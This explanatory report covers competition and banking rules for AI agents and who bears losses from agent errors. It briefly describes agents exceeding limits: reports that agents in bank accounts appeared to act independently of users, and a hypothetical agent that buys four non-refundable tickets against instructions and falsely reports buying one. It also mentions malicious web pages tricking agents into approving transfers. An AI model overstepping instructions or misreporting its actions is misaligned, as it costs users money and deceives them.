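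Meta appealed in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. In October the Commission published its full decision, in which it rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee restored meaningful access (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The order lasts until the ongoing main investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

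This was only the second such order the Commission has issued under its current procedural rules, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Ribera, the EU's competition chief, argued that by the end of a full investigation the market might already have tipped towards one company. A start-up that loses its main route to users for three years may run out of money, and fining Meta would not bring it back. If the order turns out to be wrong, by contrast, Meta will have lost some fees.

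That difference can justify acting on incomplete evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that waiting would do €100 million of lasting harm if Meta is breaking the law, and that an order would cost Meta €30 million if it isn't. Acting then has the lower expected harm if the chance of an infringement exceeds 30/130, or about 23%. The legal test is stricter than this calculation, and courts have enforced it against the Commission. In 2001 a judge suspended a Commission order that would have made the data company IMS Health license its way of organising German drug sales data to competitors, partly because the order could itself have done lasting harm. Meta can close an API again more easily than IMS could have taken back a licence from competitors already using it.

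### When the agent becomes the gatekeeper

Google and Meta both control something that rival agents need, so they can shut those agents out. Bostoen and Krämer (2025), in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, call this the foreclosure *of* agents and find the DMA surprisingly well suited to preventing it in the near term. Its rules on interoperability, default settings and uninstalling apps already apply to agents built into listed services. The Android decision a year later supports their finding in principle, but no rival has yet used the new functions.

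Bostoen and Krämer are less confident about foreclosure *by* agents, when an agent grows powerful enough to steer customers away from some businesses. The Commission would first have to designate the agent, most plausibly as a virtual assistant. The DMA defines that category broadly, as software that handles requests and gives access to other services in response, but it was written with voice assistants in mind. Designation also normally requires 10,000 business users, and it is unclear who counts as one. A shop that has built a connector for ChatGPT presumably does. It is less clear whether an airline does if the agent merely visits its website, since the airline may not know that the agent exists. Bostoen and Krämer think designation could work in the short term but that new legislation would be safer later.

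The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research group, wants to rethink the whole DMA. Its paper *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* points out that nearly every duty in the DMA restates an earlier competition case against a particular large company. ICLE sees no reason why AI should develop in the same way. It argues that the network effects that entrenched older platforms are weaker in AI, because one person gains little from other people's use of the same model. OpenAI and Anthropic also grew despite having far less data than Google and Meta. ICLE concludes that early rules for AI services could discourage innovation before anyone knows which companies will hold lasting power.

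The success of OpenAI and Anthropic is good evidence that a large company's data doesn't guarantee it the best model or the most users. It is much weaker evidence about Android, because OpenAI can build a better model than Google and still be unable to run other apps in the background of a customer's phone. ICLE accepts that established companies control important access points, so its argument counts mainly against designating new agents, not against opening existing operating systems. Even for new agents, the argument may understate network effects. An agent with more users attracts more connectors, which attract more users, whatever happens in the market for models.

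When the European Commission reviewed the DMA, many respondents wanted it to enforce the existing duties strictly, many others wanted a new category for AI services, and a smaller group, including designated gatekeepers, urged caution. In its April 2026 staff document, the Commission called for "special vigilance" towards AI and pointed to results of the existing duties, such as Microsoft letting users assign the Copilot key on Windows keyboards to other AI services. The Commission has also acknowledged that the DMA won't cover every competition problem in AI and that competition law must deal with the rest, as it did with WhatsApp.

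European regulators for competition, data protection, consumer protection and media had asked for more clarity. Their December 2025 paper, the DMA High-Level Group's *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence*, says it is uncertain how far the DMA covers AI services and that EU laws lack a common vocabulary for them. It also describes a tension between the DMA, which requires companies to share information, and EU data protection law, which limits how much personal data they may process. Agents make that tension worse, because a user who lets an agent search her messages also exposes the personal data of the people who wrote them. The Android decision relies on the user's consent, but those people have not consented.

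### The United States and the United Kingdom

American law has no equivalent of Article 6(7). Outside banking, which has its own access rules, an excluded agent provider would usually have to rely on antitrust law, and *Trinko* makes that difficult. The provider's best precedent is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that had stopped selling a joint lift ticket with a smaller rival, although the arrangement had been profitable. Meta's ban on assistants it had previously admitted to WhatsApp somewhat resembles that case, but Amazon's refusal of Muse doesn't, because Amazon never had such an arrangement with Meta.

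A court can order more once it has found that a company illegally monopolised a market. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from paying for exclusive distribution of its search engine, its Chrome browser or its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. Phone makers can therefore install a rival assistant next to Gemini. But the order, unlike the EU decision, doesn't give that assistant Gemini's powers over other apps.

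In 2019 Senator Warner and two other senators proposed the ACCESS Act, which would have let users of large communications platforms appoint a registered third party to manage their accounts, but Congress did not pass it. Warner's AI AGENT Act of July 2026 addresses the present disputes more directly, but it would still let a platform refuse an agent on security grounds.

The United Kingdom could impose duties like the EU's under its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The act lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) find that a company has "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then write rules for that company. In October 2025 the CMA gave this status to Google in search and to both Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search designation included Google's AI-generated answers but not the Gemini assistant.

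In Britain, designation doesn't automatically impose duties on a company, as it does under the DMA, so a rival agent has no claim until the CMA writes a rule that covers it. The CMA began with a lighter approach, consulting in February 2026 on commitments from Apple and Google, including a fair process for developers to ask Apple for access to iPhone features. This is much weaker than a right to the same access Siri has. The CMA can, however, write a rule for agents without deciding whether they are virtual assistants. The Act also exempts conduct whose benefits to users outweigh the harm to competition, if the company could not achieve those benefits in another way. A company might use that exemption to defend a security restriction.

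### Telling a security restriction from a pretext

All of these systems allow genuine security measures, so somebody has to decide which measures are genuine. Pattison and colleagues' principle of proportional restriction provides most of a workable test. It requires the platform to state a specific risk, give evidence of it and show that no less restrictive measure would be enough. A platform with its own agent should also have to apply the same standard to that agent.

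A platform that restricts rival agents on safety grounds should describe a risk specific enough to test, rather than just claim that agents are unsafe. For example, an engineer can check whether an agent that reads a malicious web page could approve a bank transfer, and whether the restriction prevents it. A new function has no past incidents to cite, so the platform should be able to show the attack working in a trial. If publishing the details would help criminals, the platform can give them to a regulator in confidence.

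A platform can apply the same standard through different procedures. Google can inspect Gemini's code but not a rival's, so it may reasonably ask the rival for documents that it would not ask of itself. But it shouldn't demand a better result from the rival. If malicious pages trick Gemini in three of 1,000 trials and a rival in two, Google can't cite this risk to exclude the rival while keeping the function for Gemini. A company without its own agent, such as an airline, could instead compare agents with the human travel agencies that it allows to change bookings.

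Measures less restrictive than a ban include asking the user to confirm each payment, letting the agent read but not act, and suspending one abusive account instead of blocking a whole provider. If a confirmation screen would prevent most of the harm, only the remaining harm can justify a ban.

| Refusal | Stated risk | Evidence | Platform's own agent | Less restrictive measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
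| Meta's ban on rivals in WhatsApp | Pressure on its systems | Rejected by the Commission | Kept its access | Limits on message volume |
| Google's reservation of screen automation | Outside apps could bypass safeguards | Under appeal | Has the function | Certification and user consent |
| Amazon's block on Muse | Stored passwords; no identification | Partly disputed by Meta | Doesn't need the customer's password | Scoped permissions issued at login |

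Meta's ban is the hardest of the three to justify. Google's objection describes a serious risk, but Google would have to show that Gemini handles it better. Amazon's complaint about passwords is specific and would remain reasonable even if Amazon also wanted to protect its advertising. The best test of that complaint would be whether Amazon still kept Muse out after Meta accepted scoped permissions, which need no stored password. In the United States, Amazon doesn't have to offer such terms or explain why it hasn't.

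## Banks and agents that can move money

Since 2018, European law has required banks to give other companies' software access to their customers' accounts, while no American law requires Amazon to give a customer's agent access. No other industry has a longer record of compulsory access to online accounts. Mistakes in banking can also cost a customer her savings. In October 2026, several large American banks said they were blocking AI agents.

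### From shared passwords to bank logins

Budgeting apps faced the same problem as today's agents. Mint, which launched in the United States in 2007, showed a person's bank accounts and credit cards on one page. Most banks had no official channel for sending it the data, so customers gave the app their online banking passwords. Data aggregators, which collect account data for many apps, signed in as the customer and copied the balances and transactions from the bank's pages, a practice the industry calls screen scraping.

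A budgeting app only needs to read account data, but the customer's password may also give it access to the payment page. The customer can't revoke one app's access without changing the password for all of them. The aggregator has to store the password along with millions of others, which makes it a target for thieves. The bank sees a valid password arriving from a data centre, just as a shop does when an agent uses a remote browser.

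A dedicated interface lets a bank customer connect a budgeting app without giving it her password, as R Street Institute's *What Is Open Banking?* (2025) explains. The app instead gets a limited permission, like the one an airline might issue to the traveller's agent. The customer signs in on her own bank's page and chooses which accounts the app may read, and she can later cancel that permission without affecting her other apps.

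Many American accounts now use such interfaces. The Financial Data Exchange, a nonprofit standards body, counts more than 114 million customer accounts connected through interfaces that follow its standards, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Turn Open Banking Into an Accountability Test*. But screen scraping was still common in June 2026, according to *Open Banking Regulation in 2026*, an analysis by the law firm Ballard Spahr in Consumer Finance Monitor.

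### Europe's rules for reading and paying

In Germany, the dispute over passwords began with payments. A company called Sofort let online shoppers pay from their bank accounts by typing their banking PIN and a one-time code into Sofort's own form. The banks' standard terms forbade customers to enter these codes on such services. In 2016 the German competition authority found that the terms broke competition law, because they shut out rivals to the banks' own payment service and weren't needed for security. Amazon relied on a similar rule in its Conditions of Use when it blocked Muse.

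The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which has applied since January 2018, gave customers a right to use services like Sofort's. It covers companies that read accounts and companies that start payments. Both need the customer's consent, approval from a national regulator, and insurance or a similar guarantee. The bank can't require a contract first, so in practice it can't charge for the access the directive requires. It may refuse a company only for objective, documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and must report the refusal to its regulator. This is close to the rule that Pattison and colleagues propose for agents.

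Under technical standards that took effect in September 2019, a company that enters an account must identify itself to the bank with a digital certificate, even if it uses the same web pages as the customer. The customer must also prove who she is in two independent ways, for example with a password and her phone. When she pays online, her approval is valid only for a particular amount and recipient. The bank would reject a payment of €800 if the agent had shown her €80, but the payment would go through if the agent chose the wrong €80 flight and she approved it without looking closely.

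Reading account data is easier to automate than moving money. A company can fetch the data up to four times a day without the customer present, and the customer has to prove their identity again only every 180 days.

PSD2 gives AI agents no special status. An agent provider that signs in to banks from its own servers may well be offering a service that PSD2 regulates, and would then need approval or a partner that has it. The rules are less clear when the agent runs on the customer's own computer. In November 2025 the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on new payment rules, but these have a long transition period, so PSD2 still applied in December 2026.

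The United Kingdom kept these rules when it left the EU. Its competition authority had also ordered the nine largest banks to build a common interface, and later required them to support standing permissions for payments. The customer sets a maximum for each payment and each month, and the company can then make payments within those limits without asking her again. The requirement covers only "sweeping", which means moving money between a customer's own accounts, for example from a current account into savings.

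### Section 1033 and its unfinished rule

Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act gives Americans a right to electronic information about their financial products. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took until October 2024 to finish the rule implementing that right. The rule required banks to share balances, transactions and upcoming bills, free of charge, with companies the customer had authorised. Companies would need fresh permission every year, and banks with less than $850 million in assets were exempt, Banking Dive reported. A JPMorgan Chase spokesperson called the rule "open season for more fraud and scams".

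Banking groups sued immediately, and a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule. Under new leadership, the CFPB decided to rewrite it. It sent a proposal to the White House for review in August 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). The review was still going on in October, according to Bloom Credit (2026), which sells credit-reporting software. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reported that experts expected either banks or financial technology companies (fintechs) to sue over the new rule, depending on how it treats fees.

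Consumer Finance Monitor points out that state officials might still try to enforce the old rule, because the court's order binds only the CFPB. New York legislators have proposed a state version that would ban fees and let a bank refuse a request only if it identified a specific, known risk. That bill was still in committee in June.

Whether AI agents benefit from Section 1033 may depend on how the law defines a consumer, which includes any "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for the customer. "Agent" here is the legal term for someone who acts for another person, and Congress was not thinking of software. The CFPB has asked whether a representative must owe the customer a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put her interests first, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Reopens Its Open Banking Rule for Comment*. If it must, most budgeting apps would probably lose their right to the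 customer's data. So would an agent provider that earned commissions from the banks it recommended, unless it changed its business.

### Why paying is different from reading

Section 1033 gives customers a right to information but doesn't cover payments. The 2024 rule went further by requiring banks to share the details needed to start a payment. A company with a customer's account and routing numbers can request money from her bank through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that handles most American direct debits. But the rule left the payment itself to existing law. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers errors and unauthorised transfers, and the ACH network has its own rules. None of these requires a bank to let an agent make payments through its website.

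| | Reading an account | Starting a payment |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Right under PSD2 | Right under PSD2; customer normally approves amount and recipient |
| United Kingdom | Similar right; common interface at the nine largest banks | Similar right; preset limits possible for transfers between a customer's own accounts |
| United States | Right under Section 1033; CFPB can't enforce its 2024 rule | No general right to use the bank's payment functions; Regulation E and network rules apply to payments |

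An agent that can only read a customer's bank account can still leak her salary or medical bills, and if it sees her full account number, a thief who steals the number may be able to withdraw money. The 2024 rule therefore let banks supply a substitute number that they could cancel. Misreading a balance doesn't move any money, but an agent that can make payments may pay a fraudulent invoice. The recipient may withdraw the money within minutes, and the bank may be unable to recover it.

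Agents that can move money could also put a bank at risk. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, using ordinary apps and websites. If millions of people told agents to move their savings at the first sign of trouble, a false rumour could start a run overnight.

### The restrictions of October 2026

JPMorgan, the largest American bank, discussed its policy on an earnings call on 13 October. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not give access to just any outside agent. Its finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said it was blocking some services that use customers' passwords to let agents move money, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The bank also said it was working on a safer way to give agents access.

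Other banks had similar policies. Albu (2026) reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi doesn't let outside agents sign in to customers' accounts or make transactions in them. Bank of America said on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to deposits until it had worked out who would be liable for payments that agents authorise. It wants a person to approve any money leaving an account.

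Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Axios, 22 October) that major banks had detected outside agents in customers' accounts. In most cases, customers had chosen to share their login details with the agent, which breaks most banks' rules. Some banks had also seen agents contact call centres or appear to act independently of their users' instructions. Mills named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk, but didn't say that each had found such an agent.

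Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents, but its spokesperson told Mills that it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Reuters said it could not immediately verify the reported detections, according to EconoTimes. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) reported that Richard Wurster, chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab, receives a daily count of blocked agents and said "it's not many".

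The claim that agents acted on their own is hard to assess. Mills's sources also said that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions. An agent might make a strange transfer because it misunderstood its instructions or because the customer asked for it. To tell which, the bank would have to compare the transfer with the instructions, which normally only the customer and the agent provider have. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, banks designed their fraud checks for people, not for software that uses a customer's own credentials.

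Citi's customers can still share account data with certain approved companies, and most banks either allow agents to read accounts or are moving that way, according to Mills. So an agent might be able to tell the traveller whether she can afford an earlier flight, even if her bank won't let it make a transfer. The agent may still be able to pay by card. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* reports that card networks are making it easier to pay from inside AI assistants, and that the brokerage Robinhood and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase are opening their services to agents.

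### What the banks stand to lose

The banks' security argument is stronger than Amazon's. A stolen password can cost a customer far more at a bank than at a shop, and a bank that can't tell an agent from a thief has good reason to block both. Customers who share a password may also find it harder to get a refund. By 7 December, regulators were examining how banks assign liability for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

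But banks also profit from customers who leave money in accounts that pay almost no interest. According to Albu, American lenders have told regulators that agents could move these deposits into products that pay more. Suppose a bank pays 0.01% on $50 billion of idle deposits. If agents move a tenth of that elsewhere and the bank has to replace it with funding at 4%, its costs rise by almost $200 million a year. A customer who moves $10,000 to an account paying 4% earns $399 more a year. In *The AI prompt that could wipe out banks' net interest income*, Michael Abbott of the consulting firm Accenture expects agents to threaten this income directly.

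One way to tell whether a bank restricts agents for security or to keep deposits is to see whether it would accept an agent that could move money only to accounts in the customer's own name, up to a limit she had set. A thief would gain little from this permission unless he first opened an account in her name, but the bank would still lose any deposit the agent moved to another bank. If the bank refused even this, security would be a less convincing explanation. The largest British banks already have to support such transfers.

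### JPMorgan's fees

Fintechs had complained about banks long before the October blocks. In the summer of 2025, JPMorgan sent data aggregators such as Plaid proposed fees for access to customers' data, according to Columbia Gorge News. Fintechs objected that the bank was charging for information that belonged to its customers, and that the fees would protect it from competitors. Banks replied that they had to pay for secure interfaces while other companies made money from the data.

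JPMorgan had some evidence that aggregator traffic was a burden. Aggregators made 1.89 billion requests in June 2025, according to an internal memo that CNBC reported on in July, and customers initiated only 13% of them. The rest came from software refreshing data in the background or collecting it for other purposes. These figures support a charge for heavy use, although they don't show what each request cost the bank.

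The fees may have helped save the Section 1033 rule from complete repeal. The CFPB had asked the court to strike the rule down, but in late July 2025 it said it would revise it instead. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* suggests the reversal was partly due to lobbying by fintechs and aggregators after banks announced the fees.

JPMorgan nevertheless signed paid contracts by November 2025 with the aggregators responsible for more than 95% of outside data requests, including Plaid and Yodlee, according to CNBC. It accepted lower prices than it had first proposed, and the aggregators won some concessions on how the bank would handle their requests. Small fintechs that buy data from an aggregator took no part in the negotiations, but they may end up paying part of the cost.

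The CFPB was considering a compromise in which banks would answer a certain number of data requests for free and could charge for the rest, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Spotlights Data-Access Fees* (2026). Agents could incur higher fees than budgeting apps under such a rule. Suppose a bank allows 120 free requests a month for each customer and charges half a cent for each further request. A budgeting app that refreshes a customer's data four times a day would incur no fees. An agent that checks the customer's balance every hour would make 720 requests and incur $3 a month in fees, which is a lot for a free product.

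### What compulsory access has changed

The best evidence on new companies comes from *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, in which Babina, Bahaj and colleagues counted 49 countries with government policies that promote sharing bank data. After a country adopted such a policy, venture capital investment in its fintechs rose by about half on average. Governments may have acted when their fintech industries were already about to grow, so the policies may not have caused all the increase. Investment is also only an early sign of competition, since many of these companies will fail or sell to a bank.

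Britain's open banking services had more than 15 million users by mid-2025, according to the body that runs the system. But the 114 million connected accounts in America show that banks will also build interfaces without an enforceable rule, partly because they want to end screen scraping. Without a rule, a bank can decide what its interface offers and how much to charge for it, as JPMorgan did.

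The effect of access on fraud is less clear. According to the JPMorgan memo, ACH payments initiated through aggregators were 69% more likely to lead to a fraud claim than other ACH payments. That is a reason for caution, but the bank was arguing for fees at the time, and the comparison doesn't show whether the aggregators caused the fraud. People who link new apps to their accounts may make riskier payments anyway.

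European figures suggest that checking the customer's identity does a lot to prevent fraud. In a 2024 report, the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority found card fraud about ten times as common when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the two-step check may not apply, though cross-border payments are also riskier for other reasons. PSD2 introduced the check along with the right of access, so a fall in fraud after 2019 wouldn't show that access itself was safe.

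The American banks' restrictions could slow the move away from passwords. A customer whose bank offers agents a read-only interface still has no official way to let an agent pay her bills. She may instead give it her password, or use an agent in her own browser, which is harder for the bank to detect. Congress is considering a bill, the GUARD Financial Data Act, that according to Consumer Finance Monitor would stop banks from blocking screen scraping, the older, password-based method, unless the customer had opted out. The bill concerns data, so a bank could presumably still require her separate approval before any money moved.

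## Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

In October 2026, Bank of America had not yet worked out who would be liable for payments that agents authorise. Wells Fargo has answered that question in its own terms since 24 November 2026 by treating anything an outside AI agent submits as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification", according to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026).

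Suppose a traveller tells her agent to buy one refundable plane ticket. The agent buys four non-refundable tickets at $250 each, in her name and the names of three relatives whose details she has saved. If she uses her own ticket and nobody uses the others, she loses $750. As of November 2026, no government had passed a law on who is liable when an agent buys on its own, according to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026). Older rules on contracts, payments and defective products therefore decide who bears the loss.

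### What the traveller owes the airline

If she notices within a day, nobody may have to decide whose fault it was. When a customer books directly with an airline at least a week before departure, US rules require the airline either to allow free cancellation for 24 hours or to hold the fare for that long without payment.

After that, the airline can probably hold her to all four tickets. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, a program can form a contract for its user even if no person reviews what it does. The drafters reasoned in their commentary that people are responsible for the results of the tools they use, because a tool has no will of its own. They also foresaw programs that would learn and act autonomously, and left it to courts to adapt the law to them.

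UETA lets a person who makes an error while dealing with another party's program cancel the result if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly and return what she received without having benefited from it. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* warns agent providers that they can't avoid this rule by making the customer solely liable in their terms, and recommends confirmation prompts, alerts and purchase limits.

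But the rule fits this case badly. The traveller's instruction was correct, and her own agent misapplied it. The airline's checkout page probably also showed the passenger count and fare type, which gave the agent a chance to correct the order. The rule would have helped her more if she had typed "4" instead of "1" to an airline chatbot that booked immediately.

She could also rely on the law of mistake, under which a court may cancel a contract if the other side knew or should have known about the error. An order for 400 tickets would look wrong to the seller, but an order for four could easily be for a family. When both sides use software, courts have had to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the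 exchange had no right to reverse them. The judges looked at what the programmer of the software that profited had known, and found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake. This test is harder to apply to an AI agent, because no programmer decides what it will buy.

Agency law, which covers people who act for others, would bind her in much the same way. If she had given a human assistant permission to buy tickets, the airline could usually hold her to a purchase that broke her private instructions, as long as it didn't know about them. She could then recover her loss from the assistant. But American agency law treats a program as a tool rather than a legal agent, so she may be bound by its purchase and have no agent to sue.

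A court might treat the provider as her agent instead. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could sue a software company as an agent of the employers for which it screened applications. That case involved discrimination laws that expressly cover employers' agents, so it is a limited guide to how a court would treat a mistaken purchase.

### What her bank or card company owes her

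If a thief had bought the same tickets with her credit card, she would usually have lost no more than $50. For debit cards, Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that the limit is $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning it is missing. The limit typically rises to $500 if she takes longer, and she can lose more if a theft appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days.

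These limits cover only unauthorised payments. Regulation E covers debit cards and bank transfers. Under that rule, a payment is presumed authorised if the traveller gave an agent her credentials to make payments, even if the agent did something she didn't intend, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). The Consumer Bankers Association also warns that the legal limits may not protect customers who hand over their credentials. Its members would benefit from that reading, but the rule's wording supports it. If the traveller tells her bank that the agent no longer has her permission, later payments by the agent would count as unauthorised, which would limit her future losses.

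Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) raises another possibility, that an agent's wrong purchase is an "incorrect" transfer, which a bank must also correct under Regulation E. This seems unlikely here, because the bank sent exactly the $1,000 the order called for. The law firm FBT Gibbons considers such purchases a gap in Regulation E that no regulator has addressed. The rule distinguishes between those who had permission to pay and those who didn't, but her agent had permission and used it badly.

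Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which treats a purchase as authorised if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority. As Goodwin notes, that arguably includes purchases by her agent too. She can also dispute a credit card purchase over a problem with the goods or services. But the airline supplied the tickets the agent ordered, so she would need some other complaint, such as a misleading description of the fare.

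In a card dispute, the customer's bank usually refunds her first and takes the money back from the merchant through the merchant's bank. This reversal is called a chargeback. The merchant can contest it by showing that the customer approved the order or that the goods matched their description. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services to merchants, says the merchant normally bears the loss unless it wins the dispute or an authenticated payment shifts the cost of fraud to the customer's bank. If the customer claims fraud, the merchant needs evidence that she let the agent buy. If she admits that the agent acted for her but says it bought the wrong thing, the merchant can show that it supplied what the agent ordered.

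The payment method can remove even these rights. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a protocol from Coinbase that lets agents pay with stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a constant value. Payments settle immediately, and chargebacks and Regulation E's protections don't apply. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, but usually only at the request of a court or law enforcement.

European banks must also normally refund unauthorised payments quickly, but if the traveller confirmed a €1,000 payment to the airline on her phone, her bank would probably owe her nothing. The EU's 14-day right to cancel online purchases doesn't cover airline tickets either.

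The US law behind Regulation E forbids banks to make customers waive their rights under it, so Wells Fargo can't use its new terms to avoid refunding a payment that counts as unauthorised. But where the law doesn't address an agent that exceeded its instructions, the terms give the bank an argument for refusing a refund. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* states the rule more gently, saying that the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as the customer's own.

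Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that other large American banks have also tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. On 8 December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

### What the agent provider and the model supplier owe

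*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known case about a company's responsibility for its chatbot. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. It said customers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada refused his claim and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

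British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812, including C$651 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but they could easily adopt its reasoning that a company is responsible for what it tells customers, whether through a web page or a chatbot.

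The chatbot belonged to Air Canada, so *Moffatt* doesn't make an airline responsible for an agent that its customer brings. The case would help the traveller if the airline's own booking assistant had told her agent that the fares were refundable. It might also help her against the agent provider if the agent reported that it had bought one refundable ticket, because she could argue that this false report made her miss the 24-hour deadline.

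Her contract with the provider probably limits what she can recover. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's US terms limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A subscriber who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240 of her $750. A claim outside the contract would also be difficult, because American courts generally don't allow negligence or product liability claims for purely financial losses.

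At a November 2026 banking conference, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that the law should make AI providers bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). California law doesn't go that far, but since January 2026 it has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The traveller would still have to prove that the provider owed her something.

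The EU's revised Product Liability Directive removes some obstacles to compensation for people harmed by defective software. It treats software as a product, even when the software runs in the cloud, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

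However, the directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, and not purely financial loss. It could help the traveller if her agent deleted her family photographs, but not if it bought the wrong tickets. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in other claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

If the agent provider gets its model from another company, the traveller usually has no contract with that supplier. The provider might recover some of its loss from the supplier, but only if their contract allows it. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the maker of a defective component can be directly liable to the injured person, and a model could count as a component. The traveller might therefore have a claim against the model supplier over her photographs but not over her tickets.

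### How the access route changes the evidence

If the agent books through an official API, the airline normally has a contract with the provider. The contract can require the provider to refund certain errors or cover the airline's losses. The airline's log also shows that the request was for four non-refundable tickets, which agent sent it, and under whose permission. The parties can compare that request with the provider's record of her instructions and see that the agent, not the airline, made the mistake.

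If an undeclared agent books in the traveller's own browser, the airline sees her usual laptop and sign-in. It can't tell whether she or her agent chose four passengers, and it has no contract with the agent's provider. Because a customer could buy the tickets herself, change her mind and blame an agent, the airline may doubt an honest traveller, who will have trouble proving her agent's error. If the airline's terms forbid agents, she might also lose her account by admitting that she used one.

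A remote browser's requests come from the provider's network, which leaves some evidence but may also make the order look like theft. FBT Gibbons explains that 3-D Secure, the system that card issuers use to check online purchases, looks for signs of a person, such as typing rhythm and a familiar device. If these are missing, it requires a code or a fingerprint, which an agent generally can't supply, and the purchase may fail. A completed check normally moves the cost of fraud from the merchant to the card issuer, so merchants that accept agents' orders without one may be accepting more of the risk.

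A better record doesn't always help the customer. If the API log proves that she gave the agent a token with permission to buy tickets, the airline and the bank can use it to show that the payment was authorised. She also needs a reliable record of her instructions to show that the agent exceeded them.

### How a signed payment authorisation works

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and now develops it with the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for sign-in standards. AP2 uses "mandates", statements signed with a cryptographic key, to record what the customer agreed to buy. A signed web request, by contrast, identifies the software that sent it.

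If the traveller is present for the purchase, it works roughly as follows.

1. **The offer.** The agent chooses a fare. The airline sends back the number of passengers, the fare conditions and the price, and signs them, which commits it to those terms.
2. **Her approval.** Her phone shows her the offer on a screen that the agent can't alter. If she accepts it with a fingerprint or PIN, the phone signs it. The result is a checkout mandate, which the first version of AP2 called a cart mandate.
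3. **The payment.** A separate payment mandate approves a specific amount. It can also tell the card network and her bank that an agent took part.
4. **The check.** The airline receives the signed checkout mandate with the payment details, and checks that nobody has changed the terms since she approved them. Her bank can still decline the payment or ask for more proof.

In this version, the traveller would see "4 passengers, non-refundable, $1,000" before she paid, and would probably stop the purchase. If she approved it without reading, the mandate would be good evidence against her.

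If she wants the agent to buy while she is asleep, she can't approve the final order. Instead, she signs an intent mandate in advance, setting conditions and an expiry time. The mandate's first published version had a field for whether the purchase must be refundable but none for quantity, which had to be described in ordinary language. So a program could easily reject the non-refundable fare, but the limit of one ticket would depend on how the software interpreted a sentence.

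The intent mandate might also change what the airline may assume about the agent's authority. An airline can usually rely on an agent's apparent authority because it doesn't know the customer's private instructions. If the airline has received a signed statement that she wants only refundable tickets, it can hardly claim that it believed the agent could buy others. So a merchant that accepts mandates gains evidence against false claims, but may have to pay if it ignores a mandate's limits.

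| Dispute | What the signed record can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A thief placed the order | Whether her device signed it | Whether the thief had her unlocked phone |
| The airline charged too much | The amount she approved | Very little |
| She approved four tickets without reading | That she approved them | Whether the screen was clear |
| The agent broke her limits while she was away | That the order didn't match | Who must refund her |
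| She asked for a "flexible" ticket | The words she used | Whether a fare with a $75 change fee qualifies |

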